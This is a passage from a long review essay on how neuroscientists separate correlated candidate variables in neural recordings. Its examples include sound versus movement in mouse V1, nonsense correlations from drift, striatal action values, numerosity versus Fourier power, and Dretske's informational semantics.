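The analysis failed in the scene areas because the features that drive them are among the more strongly correlated ones, even though correlations between features from different descriptions were fairly low on average (mean magnitude 0.11). Photographs with sky, for example, tend to be distant views (a correlation of 0.39) and to have fine horizontal detail (0.27). To check whether this mattered, Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels responding to the same photographs. When they gave the voxels semi-random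 sensitivities, the analysis found unique variance for each model. When they used sensitivities estimated from the real voxels, the models again shared a large part of the variance. A low average correlation between candidate variables is therefore weak evidence that the analysis can separate them, since the population may respond mainly to the few features that are correlated.

Earlier experiments had similar problems. Lescroart and colleagues measured the Fourier power of photographs from two studies that had argued for distance or scene size, and found that the more distant views in both sets had more fine horizontal detail. A third study used simple shapes and found that one scene area responded more to horizontal and vertical edges than to oblique ones. This suggests Fourier power has an independent effect, although it explained nothing unique in the responses to natural photographs.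 Either the correlations hid its contribution, or the response to artificial shapes doesn't carry over to natural scenes. Scanning more people with the same photographs wouldn't show which explanation is right, and Lescroart and colleagues proposed assembling new sets of natural images in which the features are less correlated.

### A variable missing from the data

The scene researchers could measure all their candidate variables from the photographs. Researchers studying sound in visual cortex had a harder problem, because the variable that turned out to matter was a property of the animal's behaviour.

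Researchers have long known that sounds evoke activity in V1, and *How ‘visual’ is the visual cortex?* reviews a decade of work in mice on where this activity comes from. Several studies attributed it to direct connections from auditory cortex. In *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) tested a different explanation, that sounds make mice move and movement changes V1 activity.

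The experimenters took 11 film clips and a blank, and combined the sound of each with the pictures of each. Eight mice experienced all 144 combinations four times in random order while probes recorded hundreds of V1 neurons and a camera filmed the animals. A decoder identified the film's pictures from V1 activity on 95% of trials and its sound on 18%, where guessing would give 8% or 9%. By the scores in the first section, V1 is weakly informative about which sound was playing. Because the order was random, we can also conclude that the sounds caused the difference in activity.

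Several findings counted against a direct auditory route. Responses to sound were very similar across neurons, and a single pattern over time explained 53% of the sound-related variance. Nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.82) appeared in the hippocampal formation, which receives little input from auditory cortex. In three further mice, Bimbard and colleagues cut the fibres between auditory and visual cortex on one side of the brain. They estimated that this left the visual areas on that side with less than a third of the auditory input of the other side. Decoders identified the sound on 27% of trials using activity from the cut side and 24% using activity from the intact side, and the difference was not significant.

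The films showed that the mice twitched their whiskers and made other small movements, which differed between sounds but were similar across mice. A decoder using only these movements identified the sound on 16% of trials, about as often as one using V1 activity. The researchers then compared three models of the sound-related activity, based on the sound's identity, on behaviour (facial movements, pupil size and eye position), or on both. The behavioural model did as well as the combined model and better than the sound model.

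Once one knows how the mouse moved, the sound adds no detectable information about V1's response. Movement still adds information when the sound is known, because it predicted how V1's response to the same sound varied from trial to trial, with a correlation of 0.39. The movements preceded the neural activity by about 28 milliseconds and correlated with it even when no stimulus was playing. These results fit a chain from the sound to the movement to V1.

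The data favour movement over sound, but they don't show that V1 encodes whisker movements, because they don't separate movement from the internal state that accompanies it. Bimbard and colleagues describe the signals as reflecting the animal's internal state as well as its behaviour, and sounds also changed the mice's pupil size, a sign of arousal. The filmed movements could be a proxy for arousal, much as the sounds were a proxy for the movements.

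It is also uncertain how far the result extends. With eight mice, the comparison of models could have missed a small auditory contribution, which Bimbard and colleagues don't rule out. The experiment that introduced the fibre-cutting method had reached the opposite conclusion, but it used anaesthetised mice, recorded within hours of the cut and sampled mostly the upper layers of the cortex. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* supports a separate claim, that pure tones improve V1's representation of the orientation of visual stimuli. Bimbard and colleagues' result is not a test of that claim, because they averaged the response to each sound over all the films, and an effect of sound on the response to particular images would mostly have averaged out.

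### Variables tied together by the body

In research on movement, the variables can be correlated because of how the body is built. Neuroscientists have long disputed whether neurons in motor cortex encode the direction in which the hand moves or the activity of the muscles that move it. Much of the argument concerns cosine tuning, in which a neuron fires most for one direction of movement and its rate falls off with the cosine of the angle from that direction. A neuron that encodes direction can produce this curve, but so can one that follows a single muscle.

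To see why, consider small movements of the hand on a table, all starting from the same posture. The speed at which a given muscle shortens is then approximately a weighted sum of the hand's sideways and forward velocity. If the hand moves at speed v in direction θ, this sum can be written as

$$\text{shortening speed} = g\,v\cos(\theta - \theta_m)$$

where θ_m is the direction of movement that shortens the muscle fastest and g depends on where the muscle attaches. A neuron whose firing rate rises in proportion to the shortening speed will therefore have cosine tuning with a preferred direction of θ_m, even though it has no connection to direction except through the muscle.

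If two muscles have different values of θ_m, one can calculate the hand's velocity from their shortening speeds and vice versa. Within this task, the two descriptions are a one-to-one relabelling of each other, like pascals and decibels. Neural activity has the same mutual information with both, so recording more of the same movements can't show which one the neurons encode.

A different posture distinguishes the two variables, because it changes θ_m. A neuron's preferred direction should then change too if the neuron follows the muscle, but stay the same if it follows the hand's direction in space. Adding a weight or a spring to the hand also changes the muscles' activity without changing the hand's path. The result might still be mixed, since a preferred direction can shift by only part of the expected amount.

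### Correlations produced by slow drift

Neural activity can appear to encode even a variable that has no connection to it. In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) took a public dataset of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and compared each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. By the usual test, 70.5% of the neurons had a significant correlation with the price, where chance should produce 5%. For Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, 68.8% did.

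Statisticians call these nonsense correlations, a name Udny Yule gave them in 1926. They occur when two unrelated quantities both change slowly. The standard test of a correlation assumes that the measurements are independent, but a firing rate or Bitcoin price that is high in one minute will probably still be high in the next.

Suppose we take T measurements of two unrelated series. Let a be the correlation between neighbouring values in one series and b the same for the other, and suppose that the correlation fades geometrically as the values get further apart. The standard deviation of the correlation that we find between the two series is then approximately

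$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}}$$

while the standard test assumes that it is √(1/T). With 200 measurements and a = b = 0.95, the true figure is about 0.31 and the assumed figure is 0.07. The test counts any correlation beyond about ±0.14 as significant, and two unrelated series will exceed this roughly two-thirds of the time. The 200 measurements are worth only about ten independent ones.

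The formula also shows that both series have to change slowly for the test to fail. If either a or b is zero, the extra factor is 1 and the test works as intended. When Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers, only 4.9% of neurons had a significant correlation. Longer recordings don't help, because both standard deviations shrink by the same factor as T grows.

Some common precautions don't work either. The Bonferroni correction still left 34.7% of neurons "encoding" the price of Bitcoin, because it makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests but doesn't fix the error in each test. Comparing the real correlation with correlations for shuffled prices still left 41.5% of neurons, because shuffling destroys the slow changes that caused the problem.

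Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, argues that the underlying mistake is about what counts as a repetition. He defines neural activity as correlated with behaviour only if the relationship would hold across repeats of the whole experiment, so a strong relationship within one session may be an accident of that session. He simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials with an unrelated behavioural variable, and the standard test for linear regression gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations.

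Harris then compared ways of avoiding this. If the experimenter generated the variable at random, one can generate many alternative versions by the same rules, which Harris calls pseudosessions, and check whether the neurons predict the real version better than the alternatives. If the variable is something the animal does, one can use session permutation, which checks whether neural activity predicts behaviour in its own session better than behaviour in other sessions. A third method checks whether activity is more closely related to behaviour at the same moment than to behaviour some time earlier or later in the same session. It requires that either activity or behaviour has no consistent trend from the start of a session to the end.

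In some of Harris's simulations, methods based on cross-validation, on removing trends and on randomising the phases of the signal's frequency components produced false positive rates of up to 100%. The failure of cross-validation matters particularly because researchers routinely use it to show that a decoder's accuracy is genuine. It tests the decoder on trials held out from training, but those trials come from the same session as the training trials and share its drift.

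When Meijer applied session permutation to the Bitcoin data, using prices from other dates as the other sessions, the share of significant neurons fell to 5.6%. Comparing different times within the session reduced it to 4.2%.

This can affect ordinary experiments too. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a task in which a stimulus is more likely to appear on the left for about 100 trials, then on the right, and so on. If the first block favours the left and the electrode then drifts away from a neuron, the neuron will seem to prefer left blocks. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used pseudosessions to guard against such errors when testing which neurons were related to the side of the stimulus.

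Randomisation doesn't solve every problem in this section, though. Bimbard and colleagues played their sounds in random order, so drift could not have produced the responses in V1, but they still followed the animals' movements.

### Action values in the striatum

Many studies have reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from rewards, encode action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action. Between 12% and 40% of the neurons they recorded appeared to encode action values, depending on the significance threshold. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that drift could account for much of the evidence for this widely accepted claim.

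In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance of a reward for each changes every few dozen trials. Nobody can observe the animal's expectations directly, so researchers estimate them from its choices with a model called Q-learning. After action i leads to a reward R (1 or 0), its value changes to

$$Q_i + \alpha\,(R - Q_i)$$

where α is a learning rate, and the value of the other action stays the same. The model assumes that the animal is more likely to choose action 1 when the difference Q₁ − Q₂ is larger. Researchers then regress each neuron's spike count on Q₁ and Q₂, and if exactly one of them has a significant effect, they count the neuron as an action-value neuron.

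With a learning rate of 0.1, a value moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, so it changes slowly. If the neuron's firing rate also drifts, the test will produce nonsense correlations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard analysis to several groups of neurons, most of which had no connection to the action values.

| Neurons | Real relation to the action values | Classified as action-value neurons |
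|---|---|---|
| Simulated, following one action value | Direct | 42% |
| Simulated, with randomly drifting rates | None | 42% |
| 89 from the motor cortex of a monkey | None | 36% |
| 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | None | 23% |
| Basal ganglia neurons from rats, paired with values from simulated sessions | None | 43% |

The analysis identified as many action-value neurons among neurons whose firing rates drifted at random as among neurons built to follow an action value. Doubling the number of blocks didn't reduce these false identifications, and when a firing rate wanders without returning to an average, more trials make them more common.

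Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then used session permutation to reanalyse 214 neurons that another group had recorded from the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected structures) of rats. The standard regression classified 32% of them as action-value neurons, but only 3.6% were more strongly related to the values from their own session than to those from other sessions. Part of this drop could be because session permutation is less sensitive. In simulations, it found 29% of the true action-value neurons, while the standard regression found 42%. A loss of that size wouldn't reduce 32% to 3.6%, but the test's sensitivity on the real recordings is unknown.

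Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their earlier recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. They used session permutation, pseudosessions and two tests based on phase randomisation. With each test except session permutation, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. With session permutation, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

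Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Phase randomisation is among the methods that failed in Harris's simulations. Shin and colleagues found that it gave the right false positive rate for simulated neurons, but that result depends on the kind of drift simulated. In their simulation, a neuron's underlying rates on neighbouring trials had a correlation of about 0.8, so the correlation fell to about 0.11 after ten trials, well before the end of a block, which lasted about 40 trials in the experiment. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated drift that could last for the whole session. The difference matters because another common correction, which adds the spike counts from the previous few trials to the regression, worked in Shin and colleagues' simulation but failed in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's.

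The pseudosession test has a different weakness here. Action values depend on the animal's choices as well as the experimenter's schedule, so Shin and colleagues had to simulate those choices, and the test's reliability depends on how accurately their model does so.

Session permutation avoids both problems because it uses real behaviour and doesn't require a model of the drift. Shin and colleagues argue that the test is too strict for their data because reward schedules were similar across sessions, so the "unrelated" action values were partly related. If they are right, it is more impressive that some areas passed the test. I think the reply makes it unlikely that drift explains all the value signals in these recordings, but it doesn't support the 32% figure from the other group's data.

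### Action value or something correlated with it

Besides drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a problem that would remain even if every neuron's firing were stable. An animal could learn which of two actions to choose without calculating the value of either, by becoming more likely to repeat whichever was just rewarded. They simulated an animal that directly learned its policy, the probability of choosing each action, in this way, with neurons whose firing rates followed the policy. Fitting the Q-learning model to this animal's choices still produces "action values", even though the animal never computed any. The standard analysis classified 38% of the policy neurons as action-value neurons.

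This happens because the policy depends on the difference between the two estimated values, so a policy neuron is correlated with both, in opposite directions. Spike counts are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reaches significance, and the analysis treats the other as zero. Including the animal's actual choice in the regression barely helped, and 36% of the policy neurons were still misclassified.

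Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest testing for the sum of the two values, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1+Q_2,\;Q_1-Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the experimenter sets the reward probabilities so that the two action values have equal variance, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference. A neuron that follows one action value should then be related to the sum, while a neuron that follows the policy should not. In simulations that also mixed the reward probabilities randomly across trials so that drift would not matter, 47% of action-value neurons and 6% of policy neurons passed this test, against 5% expected by chance.

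Shin and colleagues looked for signals related to the sum and the difference of the action values in their recordings. Depending on the area, between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons were also related to the sum, so it is hard to argue that they were all policy neurons. But the sum can itself be interpreted as the reward an animal expects from its situation, whatever it does. In the ventral striatum and four cortical areas of the rats, signals for the sum and the difference were stronger than signals for the individual action values. The paper's title refers to action values, but its results fit a mixture of several value-related variables at least as well.

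More recent work has added interventions, which can show what causes a signal in a way the older recordings couldn't. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers recorded 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice and concluded that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of the units. However, they again estimated the action values with a Q-learning model, so it would still take a further test to separate these values from the policy or the sum.

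Researchers have had more success separating value from motivation in the ventral striatum. A cue for a large reward raises both the value an animal expects and its motivation, so a neuron that responds to the cue could be following either. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, trained rats on a task that varied the size of the reward for correct responses and the threat of punishment for errors. A threat can motivate a rat without raising the value it expects. They found that some neurons followed value and others followed motivation.

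Action values are a harder case because, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out, a neuron might follow any combination aQ₁ + bQ₂. A pure action-value neuron has a or b equal to zero, and a pure policy neuron has a = −b, but Shin and colleagues' results suggest that the weights vary continuously from neuron to neuron. If careful experiments established that a neuron's weights were 0.9 and 0.2, whether to call it an action-value neuron would depend on how small the second weight has to be. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that researchers have to set this limit arbitrarily before they can test anything.

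## Which experiments and analyses can separate correlated variables?

To describe a neuron that follows mostly one action value and slightly the other, a researcher needs one number for how much the response depends on the named variable and another for how much it depends on everything else. Pohl and colleagues define a set of measures that provides both numbers. They intend it to organise the evidence neuroscientists already give for claims about representation, rather than to serve as a new statistical technique.

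### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

With s for the named variable, r for the population response and n for any other features in the analysis, three of the measures are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r|s)}{H(r|s)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that the response removes, so a value of 1 means one can infer s from r without error. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that s accounts for. The two have the same numerator but can differ greatly. Suppose a population's responses perfectly identify which of eight equally likely directions a grating is drifting in, and the responses have an entropy of 30 bits. The sensitivity is 3/3 = 1 and the specificity is 3/30 = 0.1, because noise and other features produce the other 27 bits of variability.

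Invariance is 1 if n explains none of the variability that remains when s is fixed, and 0 if n explains all of it.

Sensitivity and specificity also have conditional versions, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n) and I(s;r|n)/H(r|n), which hold the other features fixed. In the earlier Gaussian example, the conditional sensitivity to y is zero because y adds no information once x is known. The framework includes functionality, meaning whether later stages of the brain use the information. Establishing this usually requires intervening on the neurons.

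A nearer cause always shares at least as much information with r as a distant one. By the same inequality, later visual areas can't be more sensitive to object category than the early areas that supply their input. Using several measures helps with this problem. Pohl and colleagues point out that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, are more specific to category than neurons in early areas, and more invariant to features such as the object's orientation. These differences give researchers a reason to associate category with the later area, even though a good enough decoder could find it in both.

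The ratios are harder to apply to continuous variables, whose entropy depends on the units and can be negative. Some researchers sort the responses into bins first. Others divide by I(s,n;r), the information that the response carries about all the listed features together, which avoids binning but makes the score depend on how long the list is.

### Ripe apples and red apples

The apple example from the first section shows how these measures can mislead. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and a two-valued response matches the apple's colour on 90% of trials, whether or not the apple is ripe. The experimenter could use a variety in which all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones unripe, or a mixture of varieties in which every combination of colour and ripeness is equally common. The definitions give these scores for each set of apples.

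| Measure | Red always ripe, green always unripe | All combinations equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0 |
| Invariance to colour | 1 | 0.47 |
| Conditional sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | Undefined (0/0) | 0 |

With the single variety, the response appears fairly sensitive to ripeness and perfectly invariant to colour, although colour is the only thing it responds to. The invariance score is 1 because colour can't vary once ripeness is fixed. Only the undefined score shows that the experiment can't separate the two variables. A high invariance score is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless the other feature varied while s stayed the same.

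The mixture makes the error obvious, because the response is no longer sensitive to ripeness and changes with colour among equally ripe apples. But an experimenter has to think of colour to choose the mixture or to calculate the two lower rows of the table, which is why Pohl and colleagues warn against leaving out relevant features. Their example also includes the apple's age. Mixing the varieties would not separate ripeness from age, because ripe apples of any variety tend to be older than unripe ones.

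### Neurons that respond to number

Research on number tests these ideas well because the competing variables are easy to list but impossible to hold constant all at once. Some neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys fire most when the animal sees a particular number of items. *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* (2013) reported such neurons in monkeys that had never learned a number task. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) reported other parietal neurons whose firing changed steadily with number between 2 and 32 items, regardless of the items' size, density or colour.

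Sceptics reply that the neurons may follow some other quantity that changes with number. For an array of dots,

$$\text{number} = \text{density} \times \text{field area} = \frac{\text{total surface area}}{\text{mean dot area}}$$

where field area is the area over which the dots are spread. Going from 6 dots to 12 of the same size in the same field doubles both the density and the total surface area. The experimenter can shrink the dots to keep the surface area the same, but then dot size changes instead. Any change in number has to change density or field area, and also dot size or total surface area.

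Experimenters can vary the quantities in different combinations instead of holding everything else constant. *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in humans* illustrates this with a map whose axes are the logarithm of area and the logarithm of density. The number of dots increases along the diagonal and is constant along any line perpendicular to it. If the stimuli cover the whole map, neither area nor density alone determines the number.

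Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, used a set of this kind in a high-resolution fMRI study of 20 adults. The arrays had 6, 10 or 17 dots, three mean dot sizes and two field areas, in all 18 combinations. Participants compared arrays by number in some blocks and by mean dot size in others. A decoder could identify the number of dots from activity in each visual and parietal region tested, including V1. This does not establish that all these regions encode number, because the design made number independent of dot size and field area but not of density or total surface area. Calculated from the logarithms of the values used, the correlation of number with each of these two variables is about 0.7.

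Castaldi and colleagues therefore measured how much the activity patterns differed between each pair of the 18 kinds of array. They used multiple regression to predict these differences from the arrays' differences in number, dot size, field area, total surface area and density. This can separate number from density and field area. For example, suppose two arrays each have ten dots, but one is spread over a large field and the other is packed into a small one. A population with some neurons that respond to density and others that respond to field area would respond differently to the two arrays, while a population that followed only number would respond in the same way to both.

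In every region and during both tasks, number explained some of the differences that the other four quantities did not. When participants judged number, its contribution grew from early visual areas towards parietal cortex. Its contribution was smaller when they judged dot size, most clearly in the intermediate and parietal areas. The contributions of the other quantities did not depend on the task. This is good evidence that the parietal signal is not just a by-product of separate responses to density and area. Castaldi and colleagues also support this conclusion with behavioural evidence that people can often detect smaller differences in number than their judgements of density and field area would predict.

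When the researchers left density and total surface area out of the regression, number seemed to explain more, especially in early visual areas. They note that the regression could have attributed the effects of the two missing quantities to number. The same could be true of any quantity missing from the full list of five.

### A candidate that was not on the list

Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) proposed such a quantity in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*. Neurons in early visual cortex respond to contrast at particular orientations and levels of detail. An image's Fourier power, summed over all of these, closely follows the number of items and depends little on their size, spacing or shape. A response could therefore pass the usual controls for size and spacing and still be more closely related to contrast than to number.

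Paul and colleagues compared how well the number of items and Fourier power predicted fMRI responses. In V1 and the next two visual areas, responses rose steadily with number, and Fourier power predicted them better. In parietal and other areas where responses peaked at a preferred number, number predicted them better. The differences were consistent but tiny, with a median of about half a percentage point of variance explained in the early visual areas and one percentage point in the others.

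Such small differences make sense, because total Fourier power in these displays is roughly proportional to number raised to the power 0.47. If that relation were exact, Fourier power would be a one-to-one function of number, so the comparison depends on small deviations from the relation.

Varying contrast would separate Fourier power from number much more. Raising the contrast between the items and the background increases Fourier power in proportion, but doesn't change how many items people see unless the items become hard to make out. Paul and colleagues kept contrast fixed when they recorded brain activity, so varying it would be an obvious next step. However, they point out that dividing Fourier power by contrast would make it follow number again. If a population followed this corrected quantity, we could describe it as encoding contrast-corrected Fourier power, or as using Fourier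 power to estimate number.

Adaptation, another common test, does not separate number from Fourier power, because responses that follow Fourier power can also adapt to number. After seeing a large number of dots, people tend to underestimate the number in a later display, and some researchers take this as evidence that number is a basic visual property like colour. But *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* reports that adapting to larger numbers also makes the responses of early visual areas, beginning with V1, rise less steeply with number, and it explains the rise itself by Fourier power.

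### Number or a mixture with size

Parietal responses that depend on number may also depend on size. Pohl and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which the number a location responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items. In another study, overlapping parietal areas responded to a written numeral's value and to its size on the screen. Harvey, Fracasso and colleagues (2015), in *Topographic representations of object size and relationships with numerosity*, found maps of object size in human parietal cortex and argued that the region processes quantity in general.

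These results have at least two possible explanations. Each neuron might respond to both number and size, or some neurons in the same patch of cortex might respond to number and others to size. A voxel covers many thousands of neurons, so its response would reflect both variables in either case. In monkeys, where researchers can record single neurons, Nieder (2012) describes overlapping groups of parietal neurons that represent number, continuous extent such as length, and proportion.

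Castaldi and colleagues found no effect of dot size in any region, but this doesn't rule out a mixture. Participants were right about 85% of the time when they compared dot sizes, so their brains must have carried information about size that the analysis missed.

Pohl and colleagues suggest that a population might carry a mixed quantity most of the time and become more specific to number when a task requires it. This would fit the finding that number contributed less when people attended to size. If so, the variable that best describes a population might change with the task, and an experiment with only one task could not show this.

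The results of tests of functionality also conflict. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which inactivating number-sensitive parietal neurons disrupted monkeys' responses to number, but *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports, as its title indicates, a result less favourable to a causal role.

### Stimuli designed to make explanations disagree

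Varying several quantities in every combination uses many trials on stimuli for which the rival explanations make almost the same prediction. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared artificial neural networks as models of how people recognise images by generating images for which the networks' predictions disagreed as strongly as possible. An experimenter can use the same idea to compare candidate variables.

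They describe a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in a photograph. Owners photograph their pets with phones, and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment, so these traces predict the kind of animal. On such photographs, the network could agree with people almost every time while using a property that people can't see.

Their method starts with two networks, A and B, and two categories, such as the digits 7 and 3. For an image x, let p_A(7|x) be the probability that A gives to a 7 being present, and so on. The image's score is

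$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7|x),\; 1-p_A(3|x),\; p_B(3|x),\; 1-p_B(7|x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if network A detects a 7 and no 3 while network B detects a 3 and no 7. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the score. People then judge which digits the final image shows. Because the two networks disagree, these judgments must contradict at least one of them.

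Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 of these generated images and 100 ordinary digits. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, predicted their ratings best. On the ordinary digits alone, networks that only learn to classify images predicted the ratings better, so the ranking of the networks again depended on the stimulus ensemble.

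When both networks in a pair were sorting networks, people often saw no digit at all in the images on which the two disagreed. A test designed to choose between two explanations can therefore be evidence against both. None of the nine networks predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did, so all of them missed something that people have in common. The method could not show what they missed, because it only generates images that separate the models the researchers supply.

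### Searching the stimulus for what matters

An experimenter can also let a computer search for the variable. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004) proposed looking for "maximally informative dimensions". One writes each image as a list u of the brightness at every point and chooses a weight for each point. The weights v turn the image into a single number, x = v·u. The search then looks for the weights that maximise the information that a spike carries about x,

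$$I(v) = \int p_v(x|\text{spike})\,\log_2\frac{p_v(x|\text{spike})}{p_v(x)}\,dx$$

where p_v(x) is the distribution of x over all the images and p_v(x|spike) is its distribution over the images that preceded a spike.

An older method averages the images that preceded spikes. Neighbouring points in natural images tend to have similar brightness, so the average includes points that don't affect the neuron but tend to be bright when the important points are. The information measure suits natural images because it compares the images that preceded spikes with the whole ensemble, including its correlations. Researchers can also show the same images repeatedly to estimate the total information in a spike and how much of it the chosen dimension captures.

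This search covers far more candidates than a person could list, but all of them are weighted sums of brightness. When equally bright dots vary in size, a sum that weights every point equally gives their total surface area, but no weighted sum gives their number. The search could therefore pick out total surface area as the best dimension for a neuron that tracked number. Researchers can search for several dimensions at once, though the data needed increase steeply with each one. Because the search relies on mutual information, it also can't distinguish x from a one-to-one relabelling of x.

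### Starting from the shape of the activity

An analysis can begin without any stimulus variable. At each moment, the activity of N neurons is a point in a space with N dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate. Over a recording, the points form a cloud that may have a recognisable shape.

Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings from the mouse thalamus of head-direction cells, which fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. When the population's activity at each moment was plotted as a point, the points formed a ring. They used only the neural activity to assign each moment a position on the ring, and this position closely matched the measured head direction. The ring was also present during REM sleep, when the head was not moving. Gardner and colleagues (2022) found a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in the activity of grid cells in rats. Each grid cell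 fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, the population's activity returns to its starting state when the rat walks far enough along either one, just as going round a torus leads back to the starting point.

A variable that runs from low to high, such as running speed, can't by itself account for a ring. The analysis that finds the ring uses no labels, so an experimenter can't create it by choosing the wrong one.

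But many variables are circular, including the phase of a stride, the orientation of a grating and the time of day. A ring also has no marked starting point or direction of travel. Chaudhuri and colleagues had to compare the ring with a record of which way the mouse was facing to label one of its points "north". This comparison brings back the original problem, because in a room with fixed landmarks, the head's direction relative to the walls and its direction relative to the Earth's magnetic field differ only by a constant, so both fit the ring equally well. Turning the landmarks would separate the two, but an experimenter would only do this if they already had landmarks in mind.

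The choice of neurons can also depend on a variable. Gardner and colleagues sorted the grid cells into groups by the spatial pattern of each cell's firing before looking for the torus. They therefore used location to choose which neurons to analyze, although they did not use it in the search itself.

### Artificial and natural stimuli

Almost all of these methods work best with unusual stimuli. In everyday scenes, more objects usually cover a larger area, so separating number from area requires arrays that break this pattern. Pohl and colleagues note that researchers often choose unnatural stimulus ensembles for this purpose. In natural photographs, as in the study of the brain's scene areas by Lescroart and colleagues, the candidate variables may overlap so much that no analysis can separate them.

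Neurons may behave differently when artificial stimuli are used to separate correlated variables. Pohl and colleagues cite evidence that the spike trains of auditory neurons are more specific to sounds with natural statistics. Even if the neurons respond normally, the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a population estimates number partly from area, because the two usually go together. When an experimenter breaks the correlation, the response to ten dots will change with their area. We could conclude that the population encodes a mixture of number and area, or that it encodes number and makes mistakes in displays that an animal would rarely meet. Its invariance score is the same under both interpretations.

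Golan and colleagues regard natural images as a necessary but not sufficient test of any model of perception. They suggest searching large collections for natural images on which the models disagree, which would still separate the models to some extent. If two variables always vary together in nature, this search can't separate them, and the choice between them depends on stimuli that the animal would not otherwise have met.

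### Why the list of candidates stays open

Several of these methods include a check for missing variables. If the candidate variables together predict less of the response than repeated trials show to be predictable, or capture less than the total information in a spike, either a variable is missing or the model combines them wrongly. The networks in Golan and colleagues' experiments failed such a check.

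A list of candidate variables can pass this check and still be incomplete. Researchers estimate the predictable part of the response from the same stimuli that they use to test the candidates, so a variable they never considered would predict the responses just as well if it took matching values on those stimuli. In the experiment with a single variety of apple, "ripe" would pass even though the neurons responded only to colour. Adding another variety would expose that error, but ripeness and age would still increase together. An experimenter can remove any such ambiguity once someone has pointed it out, but cannot rule out others using a score from the existing data.

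## Is this the disjunction problem from the philosophy of meaning?

Even a complete record of what makes a neuron fire would not show whether any of its responses are mistakes. If a cell responds to every dog and also to some foxes, the record will include both animals but won't show whether either response is an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. They encountered it in the 1980s while developing informational semantics, the family of theories on which a mental state's content depends on the information it carries about the world. The problem resembles the experimenter's difficulty in choosing between correlated variables, but more data would not solve it.

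### Dretske's theory

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F (for example, that the animal in view is a dog) if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where k is whatever the receiver of the signal already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if its reading makes this certain.

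Mutual information also depends on conditional probabilities, but it is an average over all signals and stimuli. Dretske argues that one can average the amount of information signals carry, but not its content. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

He gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make it 91% likely that s is F and 91% likely that s is G, but less than 90% likely that s is both. It would carry the first two pieces of information but not the third. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may still make A less than 90% likely. His last reason is that getting the information should be enough for knowing. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones,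 we don't know that it is red, even though that is 94% likely.

Hardly any real instrument makes anything certain, since a gauge's spring could always break. Dretske replies that we calculate the probabilities with some background conditions held fixed, including that the spring works. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that even with such conditions held fixed, it is extremely hard to find two natural states where one makes the other certain.

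The requirement also rules out error. If a signal carries the information that a dog is present, then a dog is present. Dretske accepts this, and says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries at the time.

Dretske's solution is that a brain state gets its content during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds. The child has therefore misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird. Dretske compares this to a blue patch on a map, which means water because mapmakers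 use blue to carry that information, and which still means water when the map shows a lake where there isn't one.

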